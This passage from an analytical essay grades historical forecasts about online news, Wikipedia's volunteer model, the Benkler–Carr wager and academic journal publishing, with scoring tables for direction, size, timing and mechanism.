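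People have since turned this into a forecast that the last newspaper will appear in 2043, as *The New Yorker* did in 2008. But the trend line describes daily readers, and it shows what would follow if the trend never changed. Publishers would stop printing long before the last reader gave up, so on that trend printed dailies would mostly be gone well before 2043. If the decline slowed, as it usually does when only the keenest readers are left, some papers could last beyond that date.

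So far the decline has been faster than Meyer's line. On that line, a little over half of the 2004 readership would have remained in 2022, but audited weekday circulation had fallen to 38% of its 2004 level. The comparison is rough because the line tracks readers while the audit counts copies, and the audit misses most digital subscribers to the two big national papers.

More usefully, Meyer warned that the owner of a declining paper could do well for some years by raising prices, cutting the newsroom and taking out the profits until little was left to sell. In 2026 Dick Tofel, a co-founder of the investigative outlet ProPublica, told Medill that city papers owned by financial firms were "headed out of business" because of how those firms ran them. Newspapers had to shrink because they lost advertising, but their owners' choices probably affected how much reporting survived.

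### The marks for online news

Nielsen has two rows, because his forecast about free websites did not depend on micropayments.

| Forecast | Horizon | Claim | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson, July 1995 | None given | News sells cheaply and advertising covers most costs | Partly right | Right | Too vague to score | Partly right |
| Nielsen, January 1998 | 2 years, to 2000 | Most sites that don't live on product sales charge micropayments | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
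| Negroponte, 1998 | 1 year, to 1999 | Micropayment systems spread rapidly | Wrong | Too vague to score | Wrong | Too vague to score |
| Nielsen, about 2000 | None given | Free, advertising-funded sites disappear | Wrong | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Wrong |
| Shirky, December 2000 | None given | Micropayments fail, and bundles, subscriptions and subsidies pay for content | Right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Partly right |
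| Odlyzko, April 2003 | None given | Micropayments spread slowly and stay minor | Right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Right |
| Meyer, 2004 | 39 years, to 2043 | Daily newspaper readership falls towards zero | Right | No mark yet | No mark yet | Too vague to score |

Dyson's mark for size is too high. If "most costs" means at least half, advertising's 46% share of newspaper income in 2022 is well within a quarter of her forecast. But the mark ignores how far total income had fallen, and a newspaper that gets 46% of a small income from advertising can't pay the staff it had when advertising provided 82% of a large one. A single mark for direction also hides a change over time, because her forecast fitted the industry well until about 2009.

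Shirky's mechanism is rated "partly right" because free substitutes discouraged payment at least as much as the effort of deciding did. Odlyzko offered several reasons without ranking them, so a "right" rating was easier to get. Nielsen's timing would still be wrong even if most sites were charging AI crawlers by 2027, because the delay factor would be about 14 and the customers would not be the readers he was writing about.

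## Wikipedia and unpaid collaboration

Wikipedia has never paid its writers, and people doubted almost from the start that they would keep going. In December 2005 the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the site would fail within five years. In July 2006 Yochai Benkler, then a law professor at Yale, predicted that the leading websites of 2011 would run on unpaid contributions. Nicholas Carr expected those sites to rely on paid work.

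### The first estimates

*The many (reported) deaths of Wikipedia* (Reagle, 2020) attributes the first mistake to the founders, who expected too little. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started the site in January 2001 to collect drafts for Nupedia, an encyclopedia written by experts that had finished two articles by the end of 2000. In July Sanger calculated that a thousand new articles a month would bring the total close to 100,000 in about seven years. The English edition passed 100,000 in 18 months and had two million articles by September 2007. In 2002 Peter Jacso, a computer science professor, had mocked the target of 100,000 because much richer projects had failed.

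Reagle points out that Jacso reasoned from similar projects, Sanger assumed linear growth, and nobody allowed for exponential growth. But Wikipedia's exponential growth ended around 2007, so a forecast made in 2006 that assumed it would continue would soon have been too high.

### Goldman's death spiral

*Wikipedia Will Fail Within 5 Years*, by Goldman, predicted that marketers would fill Wikipedia with links to their own sites. Google ranks a page partly by the links that point to it, so a link from a popular site is worth money to anyone with something to sell. Goldman expected marketers to add more links as Wikipedia grew, and eventually to write programs to do it. Only volunteers were removing the links, and Goldman expected them to get tired of it. Wikipedia would then have to lock many of its pages or restrict who could edit. If it did neither, the pages would fill with spam until nobody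 trusted the site or bothered to clean it. Goldman made a bet on this, without stakes, with Mike Godwin, the lawyer who had written about copyright's "bottleneck", and they agreed to judge it on 2 December 2010.

A year later, Goldman's *Wikipedia Will Fail in Four Years* repeated the forecast and called the process a "death spiral". If 1,000 volunteers remove 10,000 bad edits a day, each removes ten. If 200 of them quit, the rest have to remove 12.5 each, which makes more of them quit. Goldman had watched the Open Directory Project, a volunteer-built catalogue of websites, become nearly worthless after a good start. He also thought Wikipedia would struggle to replace the people who left, since it offered neither money nor a byline. Epinions, a review site where he had worked, offered both, and he suspected that most of its early stars had left anyway.

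### Why the site survived

Goldman conceded in January 2011 that his prediction had been wrong. *My 2005 Prediction of Wikipedia's Failure By 2010 Was Wrong* attributes Wikipedia's survival mostly to a small technical change. In 2007 Wikipedia began marking its outgoing links with a "nofollow" tag, which makes search engines ignore them. A planted link could still bring in a few readers, but it no longer raised the linked site's ranking on Google. Volunteers had also built better tools for finding and removing spam.

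Goldman had treated the problem as a contest of labour between millions of spammers and thousands of volunteers. The tag took volunteers almost no effort and removed much of the spammers' reason to spam Wikipedia.

Goldman's forecast about the supply of volunteers was much more accurate. The number of active editors on the English edition, meaning people who made at least five edits in a month, fell from a peak of 53,000 in 2007 to around 30,000 by 2014. Reagle found that it then held steady. But spam probably wasn't the main reason people left. GroupLens' *Kids these days* (2012) rated the first few edits by newcomers from different years and found that the quality of newcomers had not fallen much since 2006. Editors were rejecting more of the good newcomers' work, though, and fewer of those newcomers stayed. The defences against vandals seem to have driven away useful people too. Goldman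 had noticed this suspicion of outsiders in 2006, but he gave it less weight than spam.

Goldman's milder outcome, in which Wikipedia restricts editing to protect itself, came true to a limited extent. He wrote in 2011 that he would have called his forecast mostly correct if the English edition had widely adopted a system that holds untrusted users' changes until a trusted editor approves them. The German edition has used such a system since 2008. The English edition uses it on few pages and mostly locks individual articles instead, leaving the great majority open for anyone to edit. The lightest common lock, from 2005, keeps out accounts less than four days old, and a stricter one, from 2016, admits only people with at least 500 edits. Two researchers writing in The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, credited such locks with keeping out disinformation about the coronavirus.

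By 2009 Goldman had also changed his question from whether Wikipedia would survive to whether it could stay credible while letting almost everybody edit. He asked this in a law-review article, reprinted as InformIT's *Wikipedia's Labor Squeeze and Its Consequences, Part 1*. Reagle, in *Failure and the Vision*, objected that Wales had set out to give the world a free encyclopedia, and that open editing was only the means that happened to work. On that view, locking a few more pages would not be a failure. Reagle added that holding edits for review could make Wikipedia more open if it replaced locks that kept people out entirely.

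### When unpaid work beats a firm

Benkler had a theory of why people could build something like Wikipedia. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase had explained that companies exist because hiring somebody can be cheaper than buying work on the market, which means finding a seller, agreeing on a price and checking the result. In "Coase's Penguin", an article named partly after the Linux mascot, Benkler described a third arrangement, which he called peer production, where many loosely coordinated people choose their own tasks, without wages or managers.

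Correcting a wrong date in an article might take a reader two minutes, which is worth 50 cents at $15 an hour. A publisher would spend more than that finding the reader and agreeing on terms, and the card fee alone could take half the payment. No company will pay for the correction, but the reader may well make it for free. Benkler argued that people know their own knowledge and spare time better than any manager does, so letting them choose their tasks works well when a task needs unusual knowledge that is hard to put in a job description.

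Unpaid collaboration works only under certain conditions. People must already own the tools, as most people with a computer do. The job must divide into parts that people can do separately, some of them small enough to do in five minutes. Combining the parts, including throwing out the bad ones, must take little work. An encyclopedia easily meets these conditions, but a novel does not. In Benkler's terms, Goldman forecast that throwing out the bad parts would become too much work.

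Benkler also thought that paying a site's best contributors could do harm. The others may feel like suckers for working for free, and the paid ones stop being leaders of a community and become badly paid employees. Experiments in economics have found that payment sometimes crowds out other motives.

### The wager

In July 2006 the entrepreneur Jason Calacanis offered to pay the most active users of Digg, a site where people voted on news stories, to work for him. In *Calacanis's wallet and the Web 2.0 dream*, a post on his blog Rough Type, Carr argued that a small group did most of the work on such sites, that anyone could now see who they were, and that talented amateurs would take a salary once somebody offered one. He expected the web to follow the same course as radio, where commercial stations had displaced amateurs. He also doubted that large projects could do without managers, and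 pointed to Wikipedia's growing hierarchy.

Benkler suggested a bet in a comment under the post. One to three people would look at the most influential sites in some major category, such as news filtering or images, on 1 August 2008, and decide whether they were "peer production processes" or "price-incentivized systems". Carr thought ten years would be the real test but accepted five. They never appointed the judges.

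In May 2012 Carr and Benkler each claimed to have won their wager. Carr, in *Pay up, Yochai Benkler*, wrote that companies with paid staff now ran the most popular blogs, that the most watched videos on YouTube were professional, and that the leading music sites sold record companies' work. He conceded photography and Wikipedia. Benkler, in *Carr-Benkler wager revisited*, answered that Digg had lost its audience to Reddit, which didn't pay its users either. He counted ten of the 20 most visited sites in the United States for himself, three for Carr, and seven, mostly search engines and portals, as neutral. His ten included Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which he counted twice because he listed its link shortener, t.co, as a separate site.

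The score depended on how the two sides were defined. Carr had described his side as "commercial entities", which gives him 19 of the 20 sites, all except Wikipedia. But Benkler was asking why people contribute to the sites, and had never claimed that companies would not own them.

Outsiders also disagreed about who won the wager between Carr and Benkler. The journalist Matthew Ingram, in *The Carr-Benkler wager and the peer-powered economy* (2012), decided that Benkler had clearly won, because unpaid users created most of the value on Facebook and Twitter. Alex Pazaitis and Vasilis Kostakis, in *Are the most influential websites peer-produced or price-incentivized?* (2021), concluded that paid and unpaid work exist side by side. They divided the cost of the dinner that the loser was supposed to buy, and in the passage quoted in doc.surf's *carr benkler wager*, they had Carr pay for the main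 course. Carr and Benkler had not publicly agreed on the stake. Benkler wrote in a 2011 book that Carr would be buying him dinner, and Carr later put the sum at $0.00, then asked Benkler to cook for him.

### A bet that somebody could have settled

The terms are hard to apply to a holiday photograph on Facebook. Nobody paid or told the person to post it, which fits Benkler's description. But unlike Wikipedia's editors, she isn't building anything with other people. Facebook's software decides who sees the picture, and Facebook keeps the advertising money. Readers can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether to call this peer production or free labour for a company. YouTube is even harder to classify, because an upload might come from a record label, a hobbyist, or a former hobbyist who now lives on a share of the advertising money.

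danah boyd and Clay Shirky had already had a similar argument about Wikipedia. boyd thought it would never be an encyclopedia, and Shirky replied that it would become one when people widened the meaning of the word.

Benkler and Carr could have avoided this by choosing something to count. For example, they could have asked 1,000 American internet users to record every item they opened on the 20 most visited sites, apart from search, email and payment services, during the first week of August 2011. An item would count as peer-produced if no employer, advertiser or the site itself had paid its maker for it. Benkler would win if more than half the items were peer-produced. Each man would name a judge, and the two judges would pick a third to decide doubtful cases.

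Benkler and Carr could also each have stated a probability that Benkler would win. If Benkler had said 80% and Carr 30%, a Benkler win would have produced Brier scores of 0.04 for Benkler and 0.49 for Carr. The probabilities would have shown how much they disagreed, which is unclear because both expected paid and unpaid work to continue.

Benkler and Carr could still have argued over what the rule should count. Counting every item favours Benkler, because people open a great many posts by friends, while counting only the most popular items favours Carr. Anderson and Elberse had the same problem with the long tail. But Benkler and Carr would have had their argument in 2006, before either knew which rule would help him.

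On this wording Benkler would probably have won in 2011, when status updates and tweets took up much of people's time online. Carr's case has become stronger since then. YouTube said in 2025 that it had paid more than $100 billion to creators, artists and media companies in four years, which means many talented amateurs were offered money for their work and took it. Reddit still pays hardly any of the people who write and moderate its discussions, but it sells access to those discussions, reportedly for about $60 million a year in Google's case.

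Goldman's bet with Godwin was also loosely worded, since "fail" could mean several things. This didn't matter, because by 2010 Wikipedia was plainly neither a wasteland nor closed. Vague terms matter most when the result is close, which nobody can know in advance.

### Wikipedia in 2026

Wikipedia has more than 65 million articles in over 340 languages. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) analysed the English edition from 2001 to July 2025, excluding anonymous edits and the bots the researchers could identify. Monthly edits to articles had fallen by about 55% from their peak around 2007, and the number of people making them by 69%. The fall in editors is steeper than the one Reagle reported because this study counted everyone who edited at all, so occasional contributors seem to have left faster than regular ones.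 The most active 1% now do a larger share of the work on articles and in most of the discussions around them. If they leave, the site has fewer people to replace them, which is still roughly what Goldman feared.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, is in no immediate financial trouble. In the year to June 2024 it took in about $185 million, mostly in donations, and spent about $178 million. Its endowment reached its first target of $100 million in 2021. According to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), the foundation charges companies such as Google and Meta for heavy use of its articles and slows down some of the programs that copy them.

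The loss of human readers is a bigger worry. Pew Research Center reports that bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, and that the Wikimedia Foundation found human views about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, a surge of visits from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots disguised as people, and the Foundation saw the decline only after it improved its bot detection.

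The Foundation blames AI chatbots and the summaries that search engines now place above their links. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) has the best measurement of the summaries' effect. Google made its AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France that year, so the paper compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions. Average monthly visits from search engines fell 16% for the English articles, from 4,222 to 3,559, and 11% for the German ones, from 624 to 557. English articles therefore got about 5.5% fewer search visits than they would have if they had followed the German trend. A comparison with French gave 4.8%. The loss comes to roughly 100 million visits a month.

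About 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss fell on American readers, their visits from search engines dropped by 12 to 14%. That estimate is probably slightly high, because Google extended the summaries to other countries before the study period ended.

In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) called the decline in page views and in visitors from Google "a structural shift". Fewer visits could eventually hurt the encyclopedia. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the Foundation has warned that fewer readers may mean fewer volunteers and donors. That would also be a death spiral, but caused by lost readers instead of spam.

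So far the evidence that ChatGPT has reduced editing on Wikipedia is weak. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared twelve language editions and found no significant drop in editing after the chatbot's launch. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost readers compared with other articles, but the evidence that they also lost edits was inconclusive. Reeves and colleagues found that edits to Wikipedia's policy pages suddenly fell by 22% relative to article edits, with no lasting change in trend. Because they used article edits as the baseline, their method could not have detected a decline in article editing. In March 2026, the English edition's editors decided to block text written by language models.

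### Open-source software

Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, was one of Benkler's main examples, and Carr was right that paid programmers were taking over much of the work. Linux runs all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and Android is built on it. By 2017, though, developers known to be unpaid wrote only about 8% of the changes to its core, and companies such as Intel and Red Hat paid for most of the rest. Benkler was mostly wrong to expect unpaid work, but he was right about the sharing, since the code is still free to everyone and a programmer from one company can't give orders to a programmer from another. Smaller projects often depend on one or two volunteers. In 2024 an engineer discovered that somebody had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, after spending more than two years winning the trust of the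 overworked volunteer who maintained it. Goldman had expected attackers to wear out unpaid maintainers in this way, but on a different kind of site.

### The marks for unpaid collaboration

Goldman's forecast is split into three rows because Wikipedia survived, but its volunteers became scarcer and its rules tighter. Reagle ended his review by predicting that Wikipedia would still exist in ten years, which nobody can check until 2030.

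| Forecast | Horizon | Claim | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanger, July 2001 | 7 years, to 2008 | Wikipedia grows to nearly 100,000 articles | Right | Wrong | Right | Too vague to score |
| Goldman, December 2005 | 5 years, to 2010 | Spam and vandalism destroy Wikipedia's credibility | Wrong | Too vague to score | Wrong | Wrong |
| Goldman, December 2005 | 5 years, to 2010 | Wikipedia gives up open editing to protect itself | Partly right | Too vague to score | Right | Partly right |
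| Goldman, December 2006 | 4 years, to 2010 | Unpaid editors become harder to recruit and keep | Right | Too vague to score | Right | Partly right |
| Benkler, July 2006 | 5 years, to 2011 | The leading sites rest mainly on peer production | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Partly right |
| Carr, July 2006 | 5 years, to 2011 | Paid work dominates the leading sites | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Partly right |

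The "right" rating for timing on open editing applies only to the locks that Wikipedia had added by 2010. By Goldman's own test, which was whether approval before publication would spread across the English edition, the forecast has still not come true after 21 years, a delay factor above four. Benkler and Carr each get partial credit for mechanism because people filled the large sites with unpaid posts for social reasons, as Benkler expected, and many of the most popular contributors later accepted money, as Carr expected. Sanger's "right" rating for timing is generous, since Wikipedia reached the total he forecast nearly five times as fast as he expected.

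## Scholarly journals

Scholars write journal articles without pay, but their universities pay publishers for access to them. In 1994 two researchers forecast that the internet would end this arrangement. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories, expected expensive journals to collapse. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist at the University of Southampton, wanted researchers to speed up the change by posting their own papers online.

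### What an article cost

Odlyzko (1995), in *Tragic loss or good riddance?*, began with the growth of the mathematical literature. Mathematicians published about 840 papers in 1870 and about 50,000 a year by 1994, and almost half of all mathematics papers had appeared in the previous ten years. Libraries could not keep buying and shelving papers at that rate. Computers could easily store them, since a year's papers took up 2.5 gigabytes and a 9-gigabyte disk cost about $3,000.

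Odlyzko then estimated what a typical mathematics article cost.

| Item | Cost per article |
|---|---|
| Author's time | $20,000 |
| Editors' and referees' time | $4,000 |
| Payments to the publisher | $4,000 |
| Libraries' own costs | $8,000 |
| The publisher's work, if done electronically | Under $1,000, probably under $500 |

For the authors' figure, Odlyzko assumed that a mathematician costs an employer at least $150,000 a year, including overheads, spends a third of the time on research and writes two or three papers a year. For publishers, Odlyzko multiplied an article's length by the journal's price per character and its circulation. At the *American Journal of Mathematics*, 50,000 characters at 4.8 cents per thousand and 1,458 subscribers came to about $3,500. Other journals ranged from $900 to $8,700, which suggested that the expensive ones could be published for less. If 20 people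 read an article closely, the $4,000 figure for publishers came to $200 a reading, and Odlyzko doubted that many scholars would pay that much to read an article in the library.

Some publishers replied that going electronic would save only about 30%, because printing and postage were a small part of their costs. At *Physical Review B*, a large physics journal, printing and postage took 22% of revenue. Odlyzko accepted this, but thought most of the other costs could go too, since authors were already typesetting their own papers and referees were unpaid. That left $100 to $200 for handling correspondence and $200 to $600 for light editing.

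### How journals were supposed to collapse

Odlyzko expected preprints, drafts circulated before journal publication, to start the journals' collapse. In 1991 the physicist Paul Ginsparg had set up a preprint server, later named arXiv, and within about a year nearly everyone in high-energy theoretical physics was using it. Readers who can get a paper free have little reason to object when the library cancels the journal. The publisher then raises the price for the remaining subscribers, and more of them cancel. Many mathematics journals were already losing about 4% of their subscriptions a year, a rate that would reduce them by a third in ten years. Odlyzko thought the collapse could come faster once a dean let a department choose between its journals and one of its teaching posts.

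Odlyzko wrote that "traditional scholarly journals will likely disappear within 10 to 20 years" and that electronic publications would become dominant "most likely between the years 2000 and 2010". He predicted that publishers' revenues would change little for five years, and that publishers would then have to shrink.

*Subversive Proposal* (Harnad, 1994), an email dated 27 June, covered only what Harnad called "esoteric" writing, which its authors never expected to sell. Unlike novelists, who want readers to pay, physicists want other physicists to use their results, so a price on their papers works against them, and they accepted one only because printing was expensive. Harnad proposed that every author put every new paper on a public server. He expected authors to leave their drafts up after journals accepted the papers, then replace the drafts with the final, refereed versions.

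Somebody would still have to organise peer review, the checking of papers by other experts. Harnad estimated that an electronic page would cost less than 25% as much as a paper one, while most publishers estimated 75%. He expected that once papers were free to read, publishers would have to collect this money in advance from authors, learned societies, universities or governments. New electronic-only publishers would replace any that refused.

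### Online on schedule

Journals went online quickly. *The slow evolution of electronic publishing* (Odlyzko, 1997) reports that Elsevier, the largest publisher, was due to have all of its roughly 1,100 journals on the internet by 1998. A 1991 report for the American Physical Society had expected electronic journals to be widely available only around 2020, but the society's own journals were all due online by 1998. Their delay factor is about 0.24 (7 years against a forecast 29), making this one of the few cases where a forecast put a change much too late.

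The preprint server arXiv took in around 20,000 papers a year in 1997 and more than 20,000 a month by 2024, and biologists and medical researchers have opened servers of their own. But arXiv did not replace journals. Even the physicists who used it first still sent most of their papers to conventional journals in 2013.

### Free to read, at a price

Open access means that anyone can read an article online without paying. According to *Funders open access mandates* (2026), about three-quarters of articles were still closed in the years up to 2020. In a 2018 study, Heather Piwowar, Jason Priem and colleagues found that 45% of articles from 2015 were free to read. Their figure for open access is higher partly because they counted articles that publishers had opened without a formal licence. STM, the publishers' trade association, puts the share that publishers themselves made open at about 40%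 in 2024, up from 14% in 2014.

Harnad's route, in which authors post their own copies, levelled off after 2021. Growth since then has come from articles that publishers make free to read, usually in return for a fee. Some journals are entirely free to read, while hybrid journals sell subscriptions and charge authors who want their articles made free.

Matthias, Schares and colleagues (2026) estimated these fees in *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access* by multiplying list prices by the number of open articles. After inflation, spending rose from $0.9 billion in 2019 to $3.7 billion in 2025, and the average fee over the whole period was about $2,900 an article in 2025 dollars. That average is too high because some authors get discounts. An earlier comparison with actual payments found that list prices overstated them by 20% on average, and correcting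 for this lowers the average fee to roughly $2,400.

In 1994 Odlyzko thought an electronic article should cost at most $1,000, or about $2,200 in today's money. The average fee is slightly higher, but it includes the publisher's profit, so the true cost may well be close to his estimate. But he expected cheap publication to replace subscriptions, and most universities now pay both publication fees and subscriptions.

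Harnad had said that publishers would have to charge in advance or lose out to newcomers, and both happened. MDPI, which relies entirely on author fees, collected about $682 million of them in 2023, according to *Estimating global article processing charges paid to six publishers for open access* (2024). Elsevier collected $583 million and Springer Nature $547 million, in addition to their subscription revenue.

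### Publishers' profits and market share

Publishers did not shrink. RELX, Elsevier's parent company, reports Elsevier's results as a separate business area. RELX's *Key financial data* lists that area's 2025 revenue as £2,714 million and its adjusted operating profit as £1,035 million, a margin of 38%, the same as in 2021. The figures include books and databases, so the margin on journals alone could be higher or lower.

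The five largest publishers' share of articles has grown since the 1970s and passed 50% in 2013, according to *The oligopoly of academic publishers persists in exclusive database* (2024). That count uses Web of Science, a selective index that leaves out many small journals. *Streetlight Effect in Post-Publication Peer Review* (2023) reports that four of the five account for 38.5% of works from all years in OpenAlex, a much broader index. Odlyzko expected most of these publishers to lose the journal business, but they dominate it on either count.

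### Why the prices survived

A young mathematician can post a proof on arXiv, and anyone can read it within hours. But a hiring committee may not have time to check the proof, so it looks at which journal accepted it. A journal's reputation attracts good authors, and their papers maintain that reputation. An author who moves to a cheaper journal with no reputation risks her career, while the savings go to libraries rather than to her.

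Odlyzko thought a new journal could easily build a reputation. He cited *Inventiones Mathematicae* and the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society*, which both gained high status as soon as they opened. But their editors were already eminent, and *Inventiones* belonged to Springer, which could charge for a new journal's prestige as it did for an old one's. The examples show that scholars can create a prestigious journal, but not that the journal will be cheap.

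Reputation explains why authors stayed with the journals, but it doesn't fully explain why libraries kept paying. Libraries could have cancelled their subscriptions. As Odlyzko pointed out in 1997, a committee can see where a paper appeared even if its university doesn't subscribe to the journal, and the preprint is usually good enough to read.

The cycle of cancellations and price rises that Odlyzko had expected did not get going, mainly because of the "Big Deal", in which a publisher sells a library most or all of its journals together under a multi-year contract. Suppose a university pays $2 million for 2,000 journals and hardly uses 500 of them. If it bought them singly, it could save a lot of money by dropping the 500. In a bundle, it saves little or nothing unless it also gives up the other 1,500, and the faculty would notice their loss.

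Bundles suit publishers, as music subscriptions suit record labels, because serving another reader costs almost nothing. Bundles also let publishers charge each customer what it can afford. In 2007 the University of Michigan paid $1.96 million for all of Elsevier's journals and the University of Montana paid $442,000, according to Odlyzko's *Open Access, library and publisher competition, and the evolution of general commerce* (2013).

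Readers gained access to far more serials. Between 1990 and 2010, the number at the median large research library in North America rose from about 21,000 to 80,000. Most of the increase came in the last few years, without a big change in funding. Many of these serials were not peer-reviewed journals, and Elsevier published fewer than 2,000 of them, so most of the growth came from companies that resell other publishers' titles. But researchers with good access through their own library had less reason to demand it for everyone else.

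Odlyzko knew in 1994 that authors choose journals that others pay for, and he expected university administrators to step in once they saw the cost. But administrators had less and less reason to examine that cost, because libraries took up a shrinking share of university budgets. At 40 large universities, that share fell from about 3.7% in 1982 to just under 2% by around 2010.

Author fees could have made authors care about price, but universities increasingly pay those in bulk too, through "transformative agreements" that combine subscriptions with the right to publish openly. *Estimating transformative agreement impact on hybrid open access* (2025) found that these agreements accounted for most of the open articles in hybrid journals in recent years. They also favour large publishers. *How open are hybrid journals included in transformative agreements?* (2024) found that Elsevier, Springer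 Nature and Wiley published 63% of the articles in the journals covered, but 74% of those that the agreements made free.

### What the forecasters said later

By 1997 Odlyzko was arguing that academic habits change more slowly than technology. He noted that the share of mathematics papers with a single author took from 1940 to 1994 to fall from 93% to 57%. He expected journals to move online quickly and scholars to go on using them much as before, though he still thought a financial crisis could push administrators toward cheaper journals. In the abstract of *Competition and cooperation* (1999), he accepted that publishers might keep or even increase their revenues and profits by taking over much of the work of libraries. This was his most accurate forecast about money, and it reversed what he had written five years earlier.

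In 2013 Odlyzko wrote that his main mistake was underestimating inertia, partly because he was working in an industrial laboratory and did not appreciate how slowly universities change. He had expected expensive journals to change little for a decade and probably collapse within two. Had he known then what he later learned as a professor and administrator, he would probably have doubled both periods. He still wanted open access but was no longer sure it was inevitable.

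Odlyzko still defended his cost estimates, and had better evidence for them. ArXiv spent less than $10 on each paper submitted, and a survey of almost 1,000 small journals found an average cost of $188 an article, though universities gave many of them free computing and staff time. Publishers took in about $5,000 an article, up from $4,000 in 1994 but down about a fifth after inflation. This comparison is rough because the 1994 figure covered only mathematics.

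Harnad said in the 1990s that he had given up predicting when the change would come. In *The 1994 "Subversive Proposal" at 15* (2009), he called the original proposal "inchoate" and faulted it for starting with unrefereed drafts, which physicists were used to sharing but most other scholars were not. Some feared embarrassment, and in medicine an unchecked result could endanger patients. In a reply to his own critique about an hour later (Harnad, 2009), he wrote that the main target should obviously have been refereed articles.

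### The marks for journals

Odlyzko's forecast that journals would "disappear" is split into two rows because printed journals and expensive journals fared differently. Harnad's forecasts also have two rows, one for what authors would achieve by posting their papers and one for how publishers would respond.

| Forecast | Horizon | Claim | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
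| Odlyzko, November 1994 | 16 years, to 2010 | Electronic publication becomes dominant | Right | Too vague to score | Right | Partly right |
| Odlyzko, November 1994 | 20 years, to 2014 | Expensive traditional journals disappear and publishers shrink | Wrong | Too vague to score | Wrong | Wrong |
| Odlyzko, November 1994 | None given | An electronic article can cost under $1,000 and probably under $500 | Right | Right | Too vague to score | Right |
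| Harnad, June 1994 | "Almost immediately" | If all authors post their papers, the literature becomes electronic and free | Partly right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Partly right |
| Harnad, June 1994 | None given | Publishers collect under 25% of the old cost in advance, or newcomers replace them | Partly right | Partly right | Too vague to score | Partly right |

Odlyzko was only partly right about how journals would move online. He thought new electronic journals would probably lead the way, but the established publishers made the move themselves. He allowed 20 years for the collapse he forecast, and 32 have passed, so the forecast has a delay factor of at least 1.6. Doubling the period, as he later suggested, would extend it to 2034.

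Harnad's forecast about posting depended on every author taking part, which never happened. High-energy physics came closest, and its papers did become free, but the journals went on charging. The size mark for his cost estimate is based on comparing the average author fee with what publishers received in 1994. After inflation, the fee at list price is about a third of the 1994 figure, which is within a factor of two of his 25%. However, his figure was for costs, and nobody outside the publishers knows how much of the fee is profit.

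## How often the forecasts were right

The eight case sections mark 63 forecasts from 31 sources, including 13 from Forrester. Only 17 were precise enough to be marked on all four points, and none was right on every point. Four were wrong on every point: Nielsen's forecast on micropayments, TERA's on lost jobs, Forrester's of a $1.5 billion loss for book publishers, and PwC's that e-books would take half of consumer spending on books by 2016.

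### All 63 forecasts

The forecasts in the table follow the order of the case sections, and horizons are in years. D, S, T and M stand for direction, size, timing and mechanism. R means right, P partly right, W wrong, V too vague to score and N no mark yet.

| Source | Date | Horizon | Claim | D | S | T | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 1994 | 10 | Copyright and patent law collapse | W | V | W | W |
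| Barlow | 1994 | 50 | People pay for a relationship instead of copies | P | V | N | P |
| Dyson | 1994 | – | Creators keep legal control | R | V | V | V |
| Dyson | 1994 | – | Content gets cheap, income moves to services | P | V | V | P |
| Rose | 1995 | – | Enforcement keeps piracy from denting profits | P | V | V | P |
| White Paper | 1995 | – | Owners stay offline without stronger law | P | V | V | P |
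| White Paper | 1995 | – | Recordings on demand | R | V | V | V |
| Samuelson | 1996 | – | Pay-per-use and the end of fair use | P | V | V | P |
| Biddle and colleagues | 2002 | – | Copy protection does not stop sharing | R | V | V | R |
| Biddle and colleagues | 2002 | – | Sellers earn more without locks | P | V | V | P |
| Pew and Elon scenario | 2008 | 12 | Strict controls and automatic billing | P | V | R | P |
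| Pew and Elon scenario | 2008 | 12 | Internet providers report evaders | W | V | W | W |
| Varian | 2008 | 12 | Competition defeats strict DRM | P | V | R | P |
| Shirky | 2008 | 12 | New licences replace the case for DRM | P | V | R | P |
| Carr | 2008 | 12 | Monthly fee on internet bills | P | V | R | V |
| boyd | 2008 | 12 | Controls move into hardware, works still leak | P | V | R | P |
| Forrester | 2000 | 5 | Labels lose $3.1 billion | R | P | R | P |
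| Forrester | 2000 | – | DRM and lawsuits do not stop file sharing | R | V | V | R |
| Forrester | 2002 | 5 | Digital music earns $2.1 billion | R | R | R | P |
| Forrester | 2002 | 5 | Music sales grow again, to $12.4 billion | W | R | W | W |
| Forrester | 2003 | 5 | Downloads are 33% of music sales | R | P | P | P |
| Forrester | 2003 | 5 | Lawsuits and legal services halt the slide | W | V | W | P |
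| Forrester | 2003 | – | Music subscriptions take off | R | V | V | P |
| Liebowitz | 2002 | – | Music sales dip, then level off | P | W | R | P |
| TERA | 2010 | 5 | Piracy costs Europe up to 1.2 million jobs | W | W | W | W |
| Goldstein | 1994 | – | Works on demand from a central store | R | V | V | P |
| Bowie | 2002 | 10 | Music becomes a utility | R | V | P | V |
| Bowie | 2002 | 10 | Copyright ceases to exist | W | V | W | V |
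| Veronis Suhler | 1999 | 4 | No significant e-book sales | R | V | R | R |
| Andersen | 2000 | 5 | E-books earn $2.3 billion | R | W | W | P |
| PwC | 2000 | 4 | E-books are 26% of books sold | P | W | W | P |
| IDC | 2000 | 4 | E-books earn $414 million | R | W | W | P |
| Forrester | 2000–01 | 5 | E-books for devices earn $251 million | R | W | P | R |
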